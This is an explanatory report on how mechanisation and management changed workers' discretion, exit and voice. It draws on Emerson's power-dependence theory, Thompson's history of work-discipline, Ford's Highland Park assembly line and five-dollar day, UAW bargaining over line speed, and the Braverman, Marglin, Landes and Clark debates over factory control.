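# Loss of control over work and daily life through automation and connectivity, and what it implies for AI

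## What does it mean to lose control over work or daily life?

Historians and sociologists of technology have long studied how new machines and services change how much control people have over their own lives. Assembly lines fixed the pace of work that skilled workers had once paced themselves. Mobile phones made employees reachable in the evening, and online banking and internet services became hard to live without. Each change brought benefits that people wanted, but also altered who decides how people spend their time or on what terms they can access their own money. People now ask how artificial intelligence (AI), which can take over decisions as well as tasks, will affect their control over their lives.

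In this report, control means a person's power to decide about their own work or life, a definition that fits all the cases compared here. Its three parts are discretion, exit and voice. Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, used the word for any process in which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do. This report's definition is closer to what he called freedom.

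### Discretion, exit and voice

Discretion is the freedom to decide what to do, how to do it and how fast. Research on job design often calls it "decision latitude", which Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, defined as a worker's "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day". Earlier researchers had found that executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, but could not explain why the two groups differed so much in satisfaction. Karasek suspected that they had left out latitude, and he separated it from job demands, meaning the amount of work and the time available for it. In national surveys of male workers in Sweden and the United States, symptoms of mental strain were associated with the combination of heavy demands and low latitude.

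Job demands and decision latitude were nearly unrelated in the American data, with a correlation of 0.11. A job can therefore leave most decisions to the worker and still be so demanding that they have no free evenings.

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state serves them badly. They can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. Hirschman thought economists focused too narrowly on leaving and political scientists too narrowly on complaining. Here, exit means being able to leave or refuse an arrangement without losing more than one can bear, and voice means being able to change it through bargaining, complaints, votes or the law.

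The phrase "at a bearable cost" is important in that definition. Most employees can legally resign tomorrow, but whether they have exit in any useful sense depends on what would happen to them afterwards.

### How dependence weakens exit

Dependence means needing something that others supply and for which there is no good substitute. The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the idea most exactly. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much they want what the other can provide, and falls with how easily they can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. He then equated power with the dependence of the other side. If P<sub>ab</sub> is the power of A over B, and D<sub>ba</sub> is the dependence of B on A, then:

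P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>

Two mill hands can do the same job for the same wage, with equal discretion at the machine, but differ in how much they depend on their employer. One might live within walking distance of a second mill that is hiring, while the other would have to move a family to find work. On Emerson's account, the employer has more power over the second worker, even if the employer never uses it. Emerson treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather resist.

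Dependence also tends to weaken voice, since an employer can more easily ignore a complaint from somebody who cannot leave. But people with poor exit options may still build a strong voice. Emerson listed four ways a weaker party can restore the balance. They can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find another source of it. They can make themselves more valuable to the stronger party. Or they can cut off the stronger party's own alternatives, which is how he explained coalitions. A trade union works in this last way, because a mill owner can easily replace one weaver but will struggle to replace all of them in the same week.

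Emerson distinguished these four from a fifth response, "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes their own values until meeting the demand hurts less. The relation stays as unequal as before, and the weaker party remains exposed to the next demand. This will matter for the surveys, because someone who has adjusted in this way may report no loss of control.

### Work before the factory

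Any claim that factories took control away from workers depends on an account of how people worked before. The usual account comes from the historian E. P. Thompson. *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967) describes what he called task-orientation, in which the job at hand determines the length of the working day. People work until they have brought in the hay or finished the cloth. They draw no firm line between work and the rest of life, and people used to working by the clock see them as wasting time.

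Thompson's best illustration is the diary that Cornelius Ashworth, a farming weaver near Halifax in northern England, kept in 1782 and 1783. On a wet day Ashworth might weave more than eight yards of cloth. On other days he wove two yards and spent the remaining hours threshing, mending his coat, sweeping the kitchen or picking cherries. When a cow calved in January he stayed with her, and the next day he walked into Halifax to buy her medicine. He also attended a Baptist meeting and a public hanging. Workers in many trades observed "Saint Monday", a customary day off that sometimes extended into Tuesday, and then made up the work in very long days at the end of the week. Thompson found this alternation of idleness and intense labour "wherever men were in control of their own working lives".

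Thompson himself said that this condition excluded a great many people. He based his picture of task-orientation on the independent peasant or craftsman. Once a farmer hires workers, they begin to distinguish their employer's time from their own, and Thompson dated this well before the factory. A farming manual of 1636 describes a live-in ploughman who gets up before four in the morning, ploughs until two or three in the afternoon, then tends horses, mends shoes or grinds malt until eight at night, when he must see to the cattle again. Thompson doubted that anyone kept this up all year, because ploughing is seasonal and a master cannot watch every field. But he had no doubt that regular farm servants without land or common rights lived under intense discipline. In the terms set out above, they had little discretion but some exit, since a servant who disliked a place could leave when the year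 was up.

Apprentices had even less freedom to leave, because an indenture bound them to one master for a term of years. One person's freedom could also mean harder work for another. Skilled potters in the Staffordshire of the 1830s and 1840s worked at their own pace and drank through much of Monday and Tuesday. The children they employed then worked fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday to help them catch up. Thompson judged that the labourer's wife worked longest and hardest of all, in the fields and then at home. The potters' own freedom was not secure either. In 1853 and 1854 employers had potters fined or jailed for neglecting work, often on Mondays and Tuesdays, on the ground that they had broken a yearly contract.

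Workers could also become more dependent on employers without any new machine. At the end of the eighteenth century, landowners enclosed common land while the number of people looking for farm work grew. A labourer who had lost the use of the common and could see others waiting for his job had to choose between accepting stricter discipline and falling back on part-time work and poor relief. Thompson attributed the stricter discipline to employers becoming more careful about time rather than to new techniques.

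Thompson conceded that no accurate and representative records survive of how such people spent their hours. Part of his evidence for Saint Monday comes from pamphleteers who thought the poor were idle and wanted more work out of them, so they had good reason to exaggerate. *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (Birth, 2022) argues that Thompson also misunderstood how pre-industrial societies thought about time, and so gave an incomplete picture of the change. It is safest to conclude only that independent craftsmen had a good deal of discretion to lose when factories came. Farm servants, apprentices and the potters' child assistants had much less, so moving to a factory may have changed who they worked for more than it reduced their freedom.

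### Where control goes when somebody loses it

When people speak of losing control, they may mean that a person can no longer decide something, that somebody else now decides it, or that nobody does. People often conflate these three claims in argument, but each needs different evidence.

When a person really loses control over part of their work, no one else necessarily gains it. Tannenbaum argued that the total amount of control in an organisation can grow or shrink. If supervisors begin to consult their workers, for example, the workers gain influence and the supervisors may keep all of theirs. He cited a comparison by Mann and Hoffman (1960) of two electrical power plants, one newly automated and one less so. Workers in the automated plant reported more control over their work and more influence on their supervisors, though also more nervousness when equipment was starting up or shutting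 down. This comparison is limited evidence because the plants may have differed in other ways, but it shows that more automation and more worker control can go together. Total control can presumably also fall, for example when a firm adopts a fixed procedure that neither the worker nor the supervisor may change.

In other cases, control clearly passes from one party to another. Thompson found an early example in the rule book of the Crowley ironworks, from about 1700. Some workers believed that if they finished enough work quickly, the rest of the day was theirs. Crowley disagreed, and took over the decision about when they could stop. He ordered a monitor to record each day worker's arrival and departure to the minute, and to count thirteen and a half hours of actual service between five in the morning and eight at night. Time spent in taverns, reading the news or quarrelling did not count.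 Only one clock was valid, and a warden kept the watch locked up so that nobody could tamper with it.

It is harder to say who is in charge when a whole group is bound by its own habits. Emerson noted that two parties who depend heavily on each other may both be strongly constrained though neither dominates, and suggested they might be described as "controlled by the relation itself". The same can happen among many people. For example, everyone in an office may answer messages at ten at night. No manager ordered it, and most would be glad if the practice stopped, but an employee who stops alone looks less committed than the rest. In a collective trap like this, each person takes part because others do, though many would prefer that nobody did.

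Nature can also compel people without anyone giving an order. Thompson quoted an 1800 petition from the port of Sunderland that mentioned the many residents who had to be up at all hours of the night "to attend the tides". People can't change the tides, but they created the habit of answering messages at night and could end it if enough of them stopped together.

The distinction affects what anyone can do about a loss of control. Crowley's workers could in principle have bargained with him, but the employee in the late-night office has nobody to bargain with and would need an agreement or rule that covers everyone. Real cases are often mixed, because an employer may profit from a custom it never ordered and have little desire for it to end.

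### Three workers compared

A person can gain one part of control while losing another. The three workers below are invented, and their ratings are rough judgements meant to illustrate the terms.

| Worker | Discretion | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver at home, 1780s | High. Chooses the hours and the order of tasks, as long as the cloth is ready in time | Middling. Can turn to farm work or to another merchant, if there is one nearby | Low. Haggles alone over the price |
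| Hand in a unionised factory, 1950s | Low. The machine and the foreman fix the task and the pace | Middling. Other plants are hiring, but for much the same kind of work | High. The union bargains over pay and working conditions |
| Salaried consultant with a phone, today | High over how to do the work, low over when the day ends | Good from the employer, poor from being reachable | Fair over own assignments, weak over what colleagues and clients expect |

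The factory hand has less discretion than the weaver but more voice. Whether the factory hand has "less control" overall depends on how much weight one gives to each, and there is no formula for deciding that. The ratings also depend on circumstances that have little to do with the machinery. In a town with a single mill and no union, the same factory hand would rate lower on both exit and voice, even while working the same machine.

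The consultant's case shows that how easily a worker can leave depends on what she is leaving. She could move to a rival firm within a month, so she depends little on this employer. But if every firm in the business expects an answer at night, she would have to leave the profession to escape that expectation.

### How surveys measure control

Much of the evidence on whether people have gained or lost control comes from surveys, which ask two quite different kinds of question.

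One kind of measure covers workers' influence over their tasks, and researchers usually report the result as "task discretion". Karasek's American scale, an early model, combined eight items from a 1972 survey. Half dealt with authority to decide, such as whether workers made their own decisions and had a say on the job. The other half dealt with skill, such as whether the work was creative and whether they learned new things. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) calls decision latitude in this sense a combined measure of task control and skill use. The two usually go together, but Karasek mentioned lumber graders, whose work took considerable skill and left them little authority. He also thought future studies should measure control over pace and influence over company policy separately.

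Karasek compared Swedish workers' descriptions of their jobs with official evaluators' ratings of how much education each occupation required. The two agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 in 1968 and 0.64 in 1974. This supports the accuracy of workers' reports about skill more than their reports about freedom to decide, although Karasek cited another study that had found close agreement on autonomy and variety.

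Questions about tasks leave out a lot even when people answer them accurately. The consultant with the phone, for example, would score very well on them. They cover only people with jobs, and they don't show whether a worker could afford to leave. Karasek analysed only men, reasoning that housework complicated the picture for women. He also set aside what happens in the work group and the organisation, where workers exercise much of their voice.

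The other kind of question is about how much choice and control people feel they have over the way their lives turn out, usually answered on a numbered scale. People who are retired, unemployed or caring for children at home can answer it, and it covers life outside working hours as well as work. Because the question is so broad, nobody can tell from a drop in a person's score whether the cause was an illness, a divorce or a new supervisor.

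People's feelings about control can also fail to match how much they have, in either direction. Tannenbaum described an experiment in which about two hundred clerks took over decisions about work assignments, holiday schedules, breaks and overtime from their superiors. The clerks became more satisfied with the company, their supervisors and the control they had, but less satisfied with what they had accomplished by the end of the day and with their own position in the firm. Tannenbaum thought this was probably because they now held themselves to higher standards. A survey that asked only about their accomplishments and position would have made a real gain in control look like a setback. A survey can also miss a real loss of control when people come to mind it less, through what Emerson called cost reduction.

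Unused power is even harder to detect with a survey. A person who relies on one bank for everything may feel entirely in control for twenty years and notice their dependence only when the bank closes their account.

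## What did the assembly line take from workers, and what did they win in return?

The loss of worker discretion at Ford's Highland Park plant, just north of Detroit, is one of the best-documented cases of its kind. Between 1908 and 1914, Ford replaced craft methods with the moving assembly line. Workers got higher pay and a shorter day in return. A generation later, car workers also won a union and some say over how hard a company could drive them.

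### From the craft shop to the moving line

In 1908 Ford had only 450 employees and bought its parts from outside machine shops. The parts were imprecise, so mechanics had to shape them to fit together. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, report that about two-thirds of the workforce in 1910 were still foremen or skilled mechanics. In American industry at the time, workers like these largely directed their own work and often hired, paid and fired their own helpers.

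Ford first changed the parts. It settled on a single design, the Model T, and had its parts made so exactly that mechanics no longer had to adjust them to fit. The people who designed the parts and set up the machines now made decisions that had been the mechanic's, such as how much metal to take off and when a joint was good enough.

Ford also replaced general-purpose tools with machines built for one operation on one part. A machinist at a general-purpose tool chooses where to cut and how fast. One Ford machine drilled 45 holes in four sides of an engine block, in positions that nobody could adjust (Raff 1988, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*), so its operator had almost nothing left to choose.

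Engineers also took over deciding what counted as a fair day's output. Lee (1916), Ford's first personnel manager, described the procedure from the company's side in *The So-Called Profit Sharing System in the Ford Plant*. Engineers calculated what a new machine should produce, and the factory then ran a trial. For one set of drilling machines, they expected 200 cylinders in an eight-hour day. The trial produced 210 a day for two weeks, so Ford made 210 the standard.

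Ford then rearranged the workshops so that parts came to the workers. Men who had fetched their own materials lost what choice they had about when to leave their place and what to pick up next.

On the moving assembly line, workers could no longer set their own pace. Ford's engineers first tried the line on the flywheel magneto, a part of the car's electrical system that one man used to assemble in about 20 minutes. *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), an article from The Henry Ford museum, dates the change to around 1 April 1913. Workers stood along a waist-high platform, and each added a small piece before sliding the magneto to the next person. The time per magneto fell to 13 minutes, and later to five.

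Those five minutes are the combined labour of everyone on the line. Assembly Magazine reports that 14 operators on the improved line produced 1,335 magnetos a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about five minutes of labour per magneto, but a finished one left the line roughly every 22 seconds, so each operator had about that long to do their part. A man who built whole magnetos could take longer over one and hurry the next, but if he slowed down on the line, he would have held up his neighbours. Once a chain moved the work along, the company could change everyone's pace at once.

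Ford soon extended the method to engines, transmissions and the complete chassis. The museum dates the first chassis line to August 1913, while Raff and Summers put it in October. Workers at first pushed the chassis along by hand, and later chains pulled it. By early 1914 Ford could finish a car in 93 minutes, down from 12½ hours under the old method. Weber, a journalist at Assembly Magazine, reprinted a 1915 list of the 45 jobs on the chassis line. One man's whole job was to paint the bolts and nuts on the left side of the chassis and radiator.

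Raff and Summers caution that most of Ford's production workers were still not on an assembly line in late 1913. The line affected them anyway, because it determined how many parts they had to supply and when. But precisely made parts and single-purpose tools had already taken away much of their discretion, and Raff and Summers also credit these with making production on such a scale possible. The conveyor therefore gets too much of the blame for what workers lost. It took away control over the pace of work from the people who stood beside it, but earlier changes had already removed most of the judgement from the job.

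Most of the people in these jobs had never been craftsmen at Ford. The workforce grew from 450 to about 14,000 in five years. According to Raff and Summers, only a quarter of the workers in 1914 had been born in the United States, and over half had recently arrived from parts of southern and eastern Europe with little industry. A former farm labourer from Romania working at Highland Park had not lost a mechanic's freedom, although he might have lost other freedoms of farm work. The clearest loss was to the mechanic's trade. Raff cites figures from around this time showing that about 2 per cent of Ford's jobs were clearly skilled and 72 per cent clearly unskilled. Elsewhere in the car industry, about 83 per cent were skilled.

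The assembly line is a standard example of deskilling, which the writer Harry Braverman later argued was a general tendency of work under capitalism. Deskilling also opened jobs to people other employers turned away. Ford later surveyed 7,882 jobs at the factory and found that men without legs could do 670 of them and one-armed men could do 715 (New Learning Online, *Henry Ford on His Car Factory*).

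### Why so many workers left

Ford had to hire 50,448 people during 1913 to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, an annual turnover of 370 per cent. (A table in Raff and Summers's paper counts the 50,448 as departures, but hires and departures would be close in a workforce of steady size.) About a tenth of the workforce was also absent on an average day, so Ford had to fill 1,300 or 1,400 jobs with people who did not know them.

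High turnover was normal in the early twentieth century. *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S.*, an economic history article, finds rates above 100 per cent in many industries, and rates of 200 per cent were common in Detroit. Ford's figure still needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that people hated the assembly line.

Thousands of workers left before the moving line started, so it cannot have driven them out. Over 4,100 left in December 1912, and more than 7,300 left in March 1913, the month before the magneto line started. The finely divided, repetitive work that came before the line might have driven them out, and some observers at the time did blame monotony.

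Others pointed to more ordinary grievances. Lee investigated the unrest for Ford in the summer of 1913 and listed long hours, low wages, poor housing, trouble at home, and bad conditions in the shops. He thought the way foremen and superintendents handled the men was perhaps the most important cause. Boyd Fisher, an expert on turnover, also named arbitrary foremen, along with unfair differences in pay and inadequate plant conditions. Lee worked for the company, and it could try to fix everything on his list without changing its machinery. But his emphasis on foremen is still believable, because until that autumn individual foremen could set pay and dismiss men with almost no supervision.

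The economist Sumner Slichter argued instead that workers, who had no formal vacations, skipped work to get a break from the strain of factory life.

This turnover shows that workers had some freedom to quit. Of those who left in March 1913, 71 per cent just stopped coming, and the company struck them off after five days. They could presumably do this because other Detroit employers were hiring. But leaving gave them little influence over the work, because a long queue of applicants was already waiting outside the plant and most jobs could be learned quickly. A Yale engineering student who later worked at Ford for a summer thought five to ten minutes was usually enough.

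Ford first responded in October 1913 by raising pay about 15 per cent and replacing 69 wage rates with eight, based on skill. It also stopped foremen from dismissing anyone from the company. Bundy (1916), Ford's employment manager, explained the new rule in *Work of the Employment Department of the Ford Motor Co*. A foreman could remove a man from his own department but had to write down his reasons, and a committee then usually gave the man a chance in another department. Workers gained some protection from a bad foreman, but the company kept the power to dismiss them. Turnover fell in October, then appears to have risen sharply in November and December.

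### What the five-dollar day bought

On 5 January 1914 Ford announced that it would raise minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified. It also cut the working day from nine hours to eight, part of a long decline in working hours across industry. In *My Life and Work* (Ford and Crowther, 1922), Henry Ford called the higher pay one of his best cost-cutting moves.

Under the five-dollar day, a worker who had earned $2.30 a day still earned a wage of $2.30. The other $2.70 was a "share of profits", which Ford paid only to workers who met its conditions. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (The Henry Ford, 2014) lists some of these conditions. Workers had to avoid alcohol, keep a clean home, save regularly, take in no boarders and not physically abuse their families. Men under 22 and women generally did not qualify unless they supported relatives. From the autumn of 1914, new workers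 also had to wait six months to qualify.

Ford set up a Sociological Department to decide which workers deserved a share of the profits. It started with thirty investigators and, according to Raff and Summers, eventually had 150. They visited workers' homes and asked about their habits. When a worker fell short, Ford withheld his share. A worker who satisfied the company within 30 days got all of it back, but one who took 60 days got only 75 per cent, and one who took five months got 25 per cent. The rest went to charity. Ford dismissed workers who had not reformed after six months.

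Lee insisted that the company urged no man to change how he lived against his own judgement. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that ended in dismissal. Lee also called failing to report a change of address one of the greatest crimes a Ford worker could commit. A worker at another factory might have had a harsh foreman, but he could get away from him by going home at the end of the day. At Ford, the employer now had a say in whether he drank or rented out a room, and he could lose pay if he didn't comply.

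By 1916 about 90 per cent of the workforce qualified for the payments. The company claimed that employees welcomed the visits, but according to the museum, they came to resent them. In *The Five Dollar Day*, Meyer (1981) describes the scheme as a failed attempt to reshape workers' homes for industrial efficiency. By 1921 Ford had largely dissolved the department.

Far fewer people left after January 1914, as the figures that Raff and Summers take from Slichter show:

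| Year | Average workforce | Left during the year | Turnover | Of whom dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 50,448 | 370% | 8,490 |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 6,508 | 54% | 926 |
| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,931 | 16% | 27 |

The pay rise was only part of the reason turnover fell. A recession reached Detroit in 1914, and people hold on to jobs when other employers are not hiring. Raff later estimated that the recession alone might explain up to half of the fall in turnover between 1913 and 1914.

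Some workers probably preferred their new lives, and the shorter day gave them an extra hour to themselves. But the higher pay also made them more dependent on Ford, because few could earn as much anywhere else, so the falling numbers aren't clear evidence that people had come to like the work. One employee recalled that it would almost have taken a rifle to separate the average Ford worker from the payroll. By 1916 Bundy was receiving between two and three thousand applications a day, so Ford depended very little on any one worker.

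Some people left anyway. Winslow, an investigator who spoke at the same conference as Bundy, described former shop assistants who gave up five dollars a day to sell ribbon for $12 or $15 a week because they could not bear the factory work. Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, left the Dodge plant for Ford and then went back. A day at Ford had left him too tired to read seriously or go to a concert. Unlike most Ford workers, he had a trade that Dodge wanted.

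The company also got more work for its money. Lee described the extra output as a gift from grateful men, and said that workers making gasoline tanks had gone from 800 a day with 65 men to 1,200 with 60, in a shift one hour shorter, which is about 80 per cent more per worker per hour. But William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that management told the foremen that workers on twice the wages should do twice the work, and that on the assembly lines "we just simply turned up the speed". Both accounts may be true of different parts of the factory, since tanks were not necessarily made on a line, but where the line set the pace, the increase can hardly have been voluntary.

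### Why Ford paid more than it had to

Ford had enough applicants in 1913 and was not looking for more skilled workers, so the usual reasons for raising wages do not apply. Raff and Summers explained Ford's raise with efficiency-wage theory, which holds that a firm can sometimes increase its profits by paying above the market rate. Well-paid workers may leave less often or try harder because they have more to lose.

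They tested the part of the theory about turnover with a simple formula. The daily cost of a worker, C, is:

C = w + (i + q)T

Here w is the daily wage, i the daily interest rate, which is close to zero, q the share of workers who leave each day, and T the cost of training a replacement. Raff and Summers put the fall in q at 0.52 percentage points a day after allowing for the recession, and T at $30, which is if anything too high for jobs so easy to learn. Multiplying the two gives a saving of about $0.16 a day, or roughly 6 per cent of what the five-dollar day cost. Turnover caused other problems, such as not knowing how many people would come to work, but savings from reducing them seem unlikely to cover the rest of the cost.

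Raff and Summers thought greater effort was a better explanation, and estimated that productivity rose by between 40 and 70 per cent. This explanation also has a problem, because employers should most need to pay for effort when they cannot easily see who is slacking, and the line presumably made slow workers easier to spot. Raff and Summers answered that slacking now did more harm, since one slow worker could hold up many others.

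Two years later Raff went further and called the efficiency-wage explanations implausible. He argued that Ford was sharing its unusually large profits because workers might otherwise act together against it. The company expected to make about $20 million in 1914, and the plan would cost about $10 million. Ford invited only the three local newspapers to the announcement, although the national wire services had correspondents in the city. Raff took this to mean that Ford was addressing its own factory workers.

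The two papers differ partly in emphasis, since the earlier one had already suggested that Ford was "buying the peace". Their disagreement is also hard to settle, because a threat that workers never carry out leaves little evidence. If Raff's later explanation is right, the new methods took away workers' discretion but made them more powerful as a group, because stopping one part of a tightly connected factory could stop the rest. Ford would then have paid five dollars a day partly to keep them from using that power.

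### Bargaining over speed

In the winter of 1936–37, members of the United Automobile Workers (UAW) held a sit-down strike at General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, occupying them for about six weeks. The speed of the line was one of their main grievances. The occupation prevented the company from running the machines with replacements, who would have been easy to find during the Depression. General Motors agreed to recognise the union as the bargaining agent for its members.

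Car workers had high wages before the UAW mattered. Raff and Summers cite evidence that by 1928 they earned almost 40 per cent more than workers in the rest of manufacturing. After Flint, they also gained a voice. A worker with a complaint no longer had to rely on the goodwill of a foreman or an employment office.

The United Auto Workers also wanted a say in production and investment decisions, but it gave up most of that goal in its contracts of 1948 and 1950. The encyclopedia article *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* describes how they limited bargaining to wages and benefits. Among other things, General Motors tied pay to the cost of living, and it kept the right to decide how to run its factories. *Fortune* magazine called the 1950 contract the "Treaty of Detroit", and its approach shaped American labour relations into the 1980s.

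Workers had some say over the pace of work. How hard each person has to work depends on the line's speed and on how many people share the work, so a union that cannot slow the line can still ask for more workers. Workers could also file a grievance when they thought the company expected too much of them, and the index of the UAW's *GM 2023 National Agreement* (2023) still has an entry for grievances over production standards. But the company sets the standard first, and workers then have to contest it.

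Many of them thought this was too little. *The American Worker* (Romano, 1947) described life in a General Motors car plant from the point of view of a young man who worked there. Whenever the company raised the number of units on a line, workers demanded to know what their union representative would do about it. Some asked what use a union was if it had no say in how much they produced.

Workers also limited output without permission. Raff and Summers cite a study of non-union workers in which Stanley Mathewson found that even people in very routine car-plant jobs could agree among themselves to produce less. This gave them a little control outside any contract, as long as everyone kept to the agreement and no supervisor noticed.

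The dispute over effort returned at General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio. The line could produce about 100 cars an hour, which left a worker around 36 seconds for each one. Managers then cut jobs and divided the work among those who remained. Workers went on strike for about three weeks in March 1972, and the company afterwards took back many of the people it had laid off, but it didn't slow the line. As in the 1950 contract, workers had improved the terms of their jobs, while management still decided how the work was organised.

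### How line workers judged the job

*The Man on the Assembly Line* (Walker and Guest, 1952) reports interviews with 180 workers at a new car plant. Most were satisfied with their pay and security, and many had taken the job for those reasons. But most disliked the repetition and having a machine set their pace. A minority did not mind, and some enjoyed the rhythm. Workers who performed several operations tended to find their work more interesting than those who repeated only one.

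These answers suggest that many workers knew what they had given up and still thought the trade was worth it. But the trade may have been unfair, because workers may accept a bad job when the alternatives are worse. The interviews also left out anyone who, like the ribbon sellers at Ford, found the work unbearable and quit.

Nearly thirty years later, Runcie (1980), in *By Days I Make the Cars*, found that the job's monotony mattered less than one might expect. He blamed the real problems on an impersonal company, bad materials and favouritism, which is close to what Lee had told Ford about its foremen in 1913. Some workers coped with the monotony in harmful ways, such as drinking, taking drugs and sabotage. Others played games, traded jobs or deliberately fell behind so they had to race to catch up. For a few minutes they could choose their own speed, provided they were back in position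 when the next car arrived.

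## Was it the machine or the employer that took control?

The conveyor at Highland Park set the pace of work, but Ford's engineers decided how fast it ran. If the machine itself causes workers to lose control, anyone who wants cheap cars has to accept that loss. If the employer causes it, the work could be organized differently with the same machine, through a change of owner, a union or a law. Much of the modern debate goes back to a book by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith who became a publisher.

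### Taylor and the planning office

Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, blamed the loss of control on a way of managing people that could work with any machinery. His main evidence was the writing of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who developed what he called scientific management in steelworks at the end of the nineteenth century. As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor estimated that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill. They agreed among themselves how fast to work, because employers tended to cut the rate per piece when output rose. Taylor admitted he would have done the same in their place. But as long as only the workers knew how long a job took, managers could not make them do it faster.

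Taylor's best-known example comes from Bethlehem Steel, where labourers carried pig iron up a plank and loaded it onto railway cars. Each man loaded about 12½ tons a day, and Taylor calculated that a suitable man could load 47. He chose a labourer he called Schmidt and had someone stand over him with a watch, telling him when to lift, walk and sit down. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons, and his pay rose from $1.15 a day to $1.85. These figures imply that the labour cost per ton fell from about nine cents to four. Only about one in eight of the gang could keep up. Historians later found that Taylor had embellished the story, but Braverman valued it mainly as a clear picture of what Taylor wanted.

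A pig-iron handler decides little except when to lift and when to rest, but a machinist makes many decisions. Taylor counted twelve variables in cutting metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Over 26 years he recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of their own judgement.

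Braverman drew three principles from this. Managers collect what the workers know, move the planning into their own office, and use that knowledge to dictate each step. None of this requires a new machine, and machines come in afterwards because engineers can more easily mechanise a job that managers have already reduced to a few fixed movements. Braverman thought employers also favoured machines that let them direct the work from the office. The division between planning and doing the work then becomes hard to undo, since workers who only tend the machine never learn the whole process.

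Braverman didn't think machinery had to have this effect. Adam Smith had praised the division of pin-making into about eighteen operations, but by Braverman's time a single machine turned coils of wire into pins ready for sale, so nobody needed to spend their life sharpening points. He argued that a group of workers could design, run and repair such machines together, and that only the economics of capitalism prevented it.

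### What Braverman said about skill

Braverman expected skill to collect among managers and engineers, while most workers understood less and less of what they were helping to make. Readers often take him to have claimed that all work steadily loses skill, but the sociologist John Bellamy Foster points out in an introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book that he claimed no such thing about the average. Production uses far more science than it once did, so its average skill content has obviously risen. Refuting Braverman would therefore take evidence of growing skill among ordinary workers, not just a growing number of engineers.

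*Braverman and Class Composition* (Woodcock, Briley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more damaging complaint, that Braverman described employers subduing workers without explaining when workers fight back. He had deliberately left trade unions out of his book, but a plan drawn up in an office may fail on the shop floor. *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade* (St John, 2025) describes employers who moved shoemaking into factories but had only limited success in getting more effort from their workers, because they managed the factories badly and a determined union held effort down.

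Woodcock and colleagues also cite Sheila Cohen's objection that workers often care more about pay and how hard they have to work than about control. Walker and Guest's interviews with car workers partly support this. But effort and control are hard to separate on an assembly line, because whoever sets the speed also determines how hard people have to work.

### Why did the first factories have such strict rules?

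Taylor started with workers who were already under one roof. In Britain a century earlier, many weavers and knitters worked at home for merchants who supplied the material and paid by the piece, an arrangement called putting-out. Others rented a machine in a workshop and came and went as they pleased. *Factory Discipline* (Clark, 2003) gives the example of knitting frames in the 1840s. A frame worth 120 shillings rented for one shilling a week, so its owner collected about 43 per cent of its value each year however slowly the knitter worked, and had little reason to care what hours the knitter kept.

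Factory owners fixed the hours and punished behaviour that had little to do with output. One early cotton mill fined its workers for looking out of the window, for dancing, and in one case for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face".

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1974 that owners built factories to gain this kind of control. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, sets out Marglin's case alongside the historian David Landes's reply. In Marglin's account, merchants first gave each home worker a single step in production, so that only the merchants knew the whole business. Home workers could still choose their pace and steal some of the material, so owners brought them into factories to supervise them. The owners made more money, but Marglin denied that factories produced more goods from the same labour and materials.

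Landes conceded that owners wanted supervision, but he argued that what made the British factory succeed was "not the wish, but the muscle". Cottage industry was so cheap, in his view, that no factory could have beaten it without power-driven machines.

Clark agreed that factories were more profitable, but thought most of the gain came from harder work. Workers disliked the rules but accepted them because they earned more. In an earlier article with the same title, Clark (1994) wrote, "Workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder."

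The three explanations lead to different expectations about what historians should find:

| Evidence | Marglin: owners wanted control | Landes: powered machines were more efficient | Clark: workers accepted rules for higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories with hand-operated machines | Should succeed | Should fail | Should fail, because harder work saves little on cheap equipment |
| Workers' pay | Need not make up for harder work and lost freedom | Could rise with output | Must rise enough to make up for both |
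| Strict rules | Wherever owners can impose them | Wherever powered machines need them | Mainly where each worker uses expensive equipment |

The evidence on hand-operated factories mostly goes against Marglin. Clark reports that owners tried factories for handloom weaving and hand knitting, and that these failed before powered machines arrived. But Berg describes an important exception, Richard Arkwright's water frame. This spinning machine, patented in 1769, was originally small and had a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well, and people could have used such machines in their cottages. Arkwright's partnership licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. A historian whom Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright feared people would copy a smaller machine at home. That motive is a guess, but the licensing terms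 were an owner's decision, and they helped tie this machine to the factory.

Factories could divide work among many people without keeping strict hours, although many people assume that one absent worker would have held up everyone else. In potteries, a single piece could pass through 29 pairs of hands, yet owners let people keep their own hours into the twentieth century. Their equipment was cheap, and they stored enough half-finished ware between stages to keep work going. In the pin factories of Warrington in 1843, where the work had 14 steps and the machinery was simple, fewer than half the workers turned up on Mondays.

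Clark calculated what such freedom would have cost a typical weaving mill. Opening for longer hours and keeping more stock would have added about 3 per cent to the wage bill. Strict discipline saved much more because the machines were expensive and each loom produced more cloth in a week, so the owner could afford to pay up to 25 per cent more for each unit of work.

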